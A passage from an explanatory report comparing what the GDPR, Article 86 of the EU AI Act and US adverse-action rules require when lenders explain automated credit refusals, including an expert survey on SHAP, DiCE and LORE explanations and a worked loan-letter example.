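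The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation was accurate. It worried that companies could otherwise give false information without consequences. Its expert had proposed a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own score. With the formula, CK could have recalculated her score, and the list would have helped to show whether the agency used that formula.

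The CJEU did not adopt this proposal. It answered that people can check the data held about them under a different part of Article 15, and it sent disputes over protected information to the authority or the court. In practice, a recipient who doubts an explanation needs someone else to test it. Data protection authorities are well placed to do so because the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need for their tasks. That could include the model itself, which would give them far more information than the letters a group of applicants could collect.

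The right to see one's data also helps applicants discover hidden features. The Court notes that this right extends to a credit profile that the company generated itself. If the bank had looked up the applicant's payment history, the applicant could ask for it and would then know that varying the answers on the form tests only part of the input.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Many decisions involve both software and a person. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems, so it can cover a refusal that a bank employee signs. The person affected may ask for an explanation if:

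- the system is one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way
- they consider that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

People affected by a decision must ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for an explanation, not the company that built it. The deployer owes them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

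Only the second of these resembles an outcome explanation. Querying the classifier would not reveal the system's role, which depends on how the bank uses it, including whether the employee saw a score or a recommendation and whether they were free to depart from it.

It is hard to say whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act as a whole was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected.

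However, Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending regulation does not change it. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions not yet in force and not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, Article 86 therefore began to apply on that date.

A bank would have two arguments against this reading:

- Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is itself in the postponed part of the Act. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so the bank could say that it has nothing to apply to until December 2027.
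- Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were already in use before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if their design changes significantly after that date. If the date is 2 December 2027, a bank that already uses its software could owe no explanation under Article 86 until it redesigns the system.

The second argument could matter for much longer than the first, because some banks may keep a model for years without changing it significantly. An applicant refused in October 2026 can cite Article 86 but will probably face a dispute about it. The right under the GDPR does not depend on any of these dates.

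### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give applicants specific, principal reasons for an adverse decision, whether or not software made it. These rules apply only to lenders. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has its own notice requirements for anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers (Federal Register, 2024).

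In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, concluded that a lender must still comply with the law when it uses a model that nobody can read. According to *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a lender cannot use complex algorithms as an excuse for failing to give specific, principal reasons, even if it can't identify those reasons accurately. On this view, a lender that can't explain its black box cannot lawfully use it to refuse people.

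The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a summary by another law firm, WBK, reports that the bureau withdrew multiple items on adverse-action notices and complex credit models.

Withdrawing the circular did not repeal the duties in ECOA and Regulation B. The circular gave the bureau's interpretation of those duties, and a court could reach the same interpretation without it. But lenders and applicants no longer have an official statement that using a black-box model does not excuse a lender from them.

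### How legal experts judged four explanations

Rules written in general terms leave much to lawyers' judgment. State and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and lawyers, surveyed experts on the GDPR and automated decisions to find out how lawyers would assess the output of real explanation methods. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of around half an hour each.

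The experts took the role of a legal consultant inside a bank. The bank's system was a random forest trained on German credit data, with an accuracy of 0.815, and it had refused two customers. One refusal was correct and the other was a mistake. Every expert saw a SHAP plot for the whole model, followed by two of three explanations of the single decision:

- SHAP values for the customer, shown in plots
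- two altered cases from DiCE, a program that searches for several different counterfactuals
- a rule and a counterfactual rule from LORE.

The table shows how the experts judged them. Each expert judged each explanation twice, once for each customer.

| Explanation | Experts | Could the customer use it to contest the decision? | Could the customer use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
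|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, whole model | 9 | no | no |
| SHAP, single decision | 8 | evenly split | no |
| DiCE | 6 | yes, by a small majority | no |
| LORE | 4 | no, or undecided | opinions varied |

The experts thought that none of the four clearly complied with the GDPR. They disagreed most about LORE, with descriptions ranging from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible". They complained that it didn't show how changes other than the one it suggested would affect the decision. Explanation cards address this gap by stating where a piece of advice remains valid.

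The judgment on DiCE fits reasonably well with the CJEU's remark about variations in the data, but also shows the limits of that remark. One expert thought a customer would be happy with the explanation because they could learn from it how to improve their chances, but did not see how it could help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

Some experts also wanted a justification, meaning a reason why the bank's criteria were lawful and sensible. One said in an interview that most of these explanations lack the arguments a person would want to make. For instance, an applicant who contests the age limit has to argue that it is unfair, and the classifier's behaviour is only the starting point for that argument. The experts' answers were almost the same whether or not the refusal was correct.

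State and colleagues stress that their study is small, and only four people judged LORE. The experts saw plots, tables and rules largely as the software produces them, with a short description. They repeatedly asked for plain text, and one called the explanations a good intermediate stage before a final product. Their verdict therefore applies more to the raw output of these methods than to a letter a bank might write from it. No customers took part, so the experts could only guess what an average customer would understand.

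### Comparing the rules with the methods

The table compares what each law asks for with what the three main kinds of answer supply.

| Law | What it asks for | Feature weights | Sufficient reason | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in an intelligible form | which data counted and how much, but not how they combine | conditions that guarantee the result, but possibly not all the data used | how different data would have changed the result, which a court could accept |
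| AI Act, Article 86 | the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | possible main elements, nothing about the role | possible main elements, nothing about the role | what would have changed the output, nothing about the role |
| ECOA and Regulation B | specific, principal reasons for the refusal | a ranking from which to choose the reasons | a specific reason, often one of several | changes that the lender must restate as reasons |

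Suppose the bank sends the young loan applicant the SHAP values in words: "All four of your answers counted equally against you." This is true of the classifier, but it closely resembles the statement about equal weighting that the Austrian court found inadequate. It has the same fault, because the applicant can't tell from it how the answers led to the refusal. It also raises a problem under American law, because the four answers are tied and the weights therefore give no basis for calling any of them a principal reason.

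The sufficient reason "you are not over 25 and not a clerk" works better as an American notice because it is specific and guarantees the refusal. However, three other pairs of answers also guarantee it, and the phrase "principal reasons" doesn't specify which pair the bank should choose.

It is unclear whether a principal reason should be a sufficient one. A lawyer might instead ask what made the difference. No single answer did, since changing any one answer leaves the decision at "deny". The pair "not a clerk and no car" did, because changing both would have reversed the decision, although the pair doesn't guarantee a refusal. Both interpretations of "reason" are natural, and they lead to different notices.

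The sufficient reason has a clearer weakness under the GDPR, which entitles the applicant to know which data the software used. It omits the amount and the car, which the bank also used.

The two minimal reversals are the most promising basis for a European letter: "We would have granted the loan if you had been over 25 and asked for at most 5k, or if you had been a clerk and owned a car. No smaller change would have been enough." This wording mentions all four features, shows how they combine, and is true of the real classifier. To meet Article 86, the bank would also have to explain what the software and the bank's employee each did. For an American notice, it could add a sentence that states the reasons directly, such as "You met neither set of conditions."

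Such a letter is possible because the loan classifier is simple. A model with 30 features could have hundreds of minimal reversals, and the bank would then have to choose between a complete answer and a concise one. The CJEU requires concision but doesn't say what a company may leave out. The word "meaningful", which appears in both European laws, doesn't settle this either. The judgment doesn't interpret it as strictly as Günther and colleagues define "informative". If a court did, a single counterfactual from a complex model might fail unless the bank also stated how far the advice extends.

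What the bank leaves out of an explanation matters most when the omitted reason is unlawful. Lending only to men with jobs would be unlawful whatever the bank wrote in its letters, but the letters affect whether anyone finds out. If the bank refuses a woman without a job, it could defend "no job" as a specific and principal reason under the American rule, and as a main element of the decision under Article 86. Its defense would be weaker under the GDPR, because an explanation that omitted her sex would not tell her which of her data the software had used.
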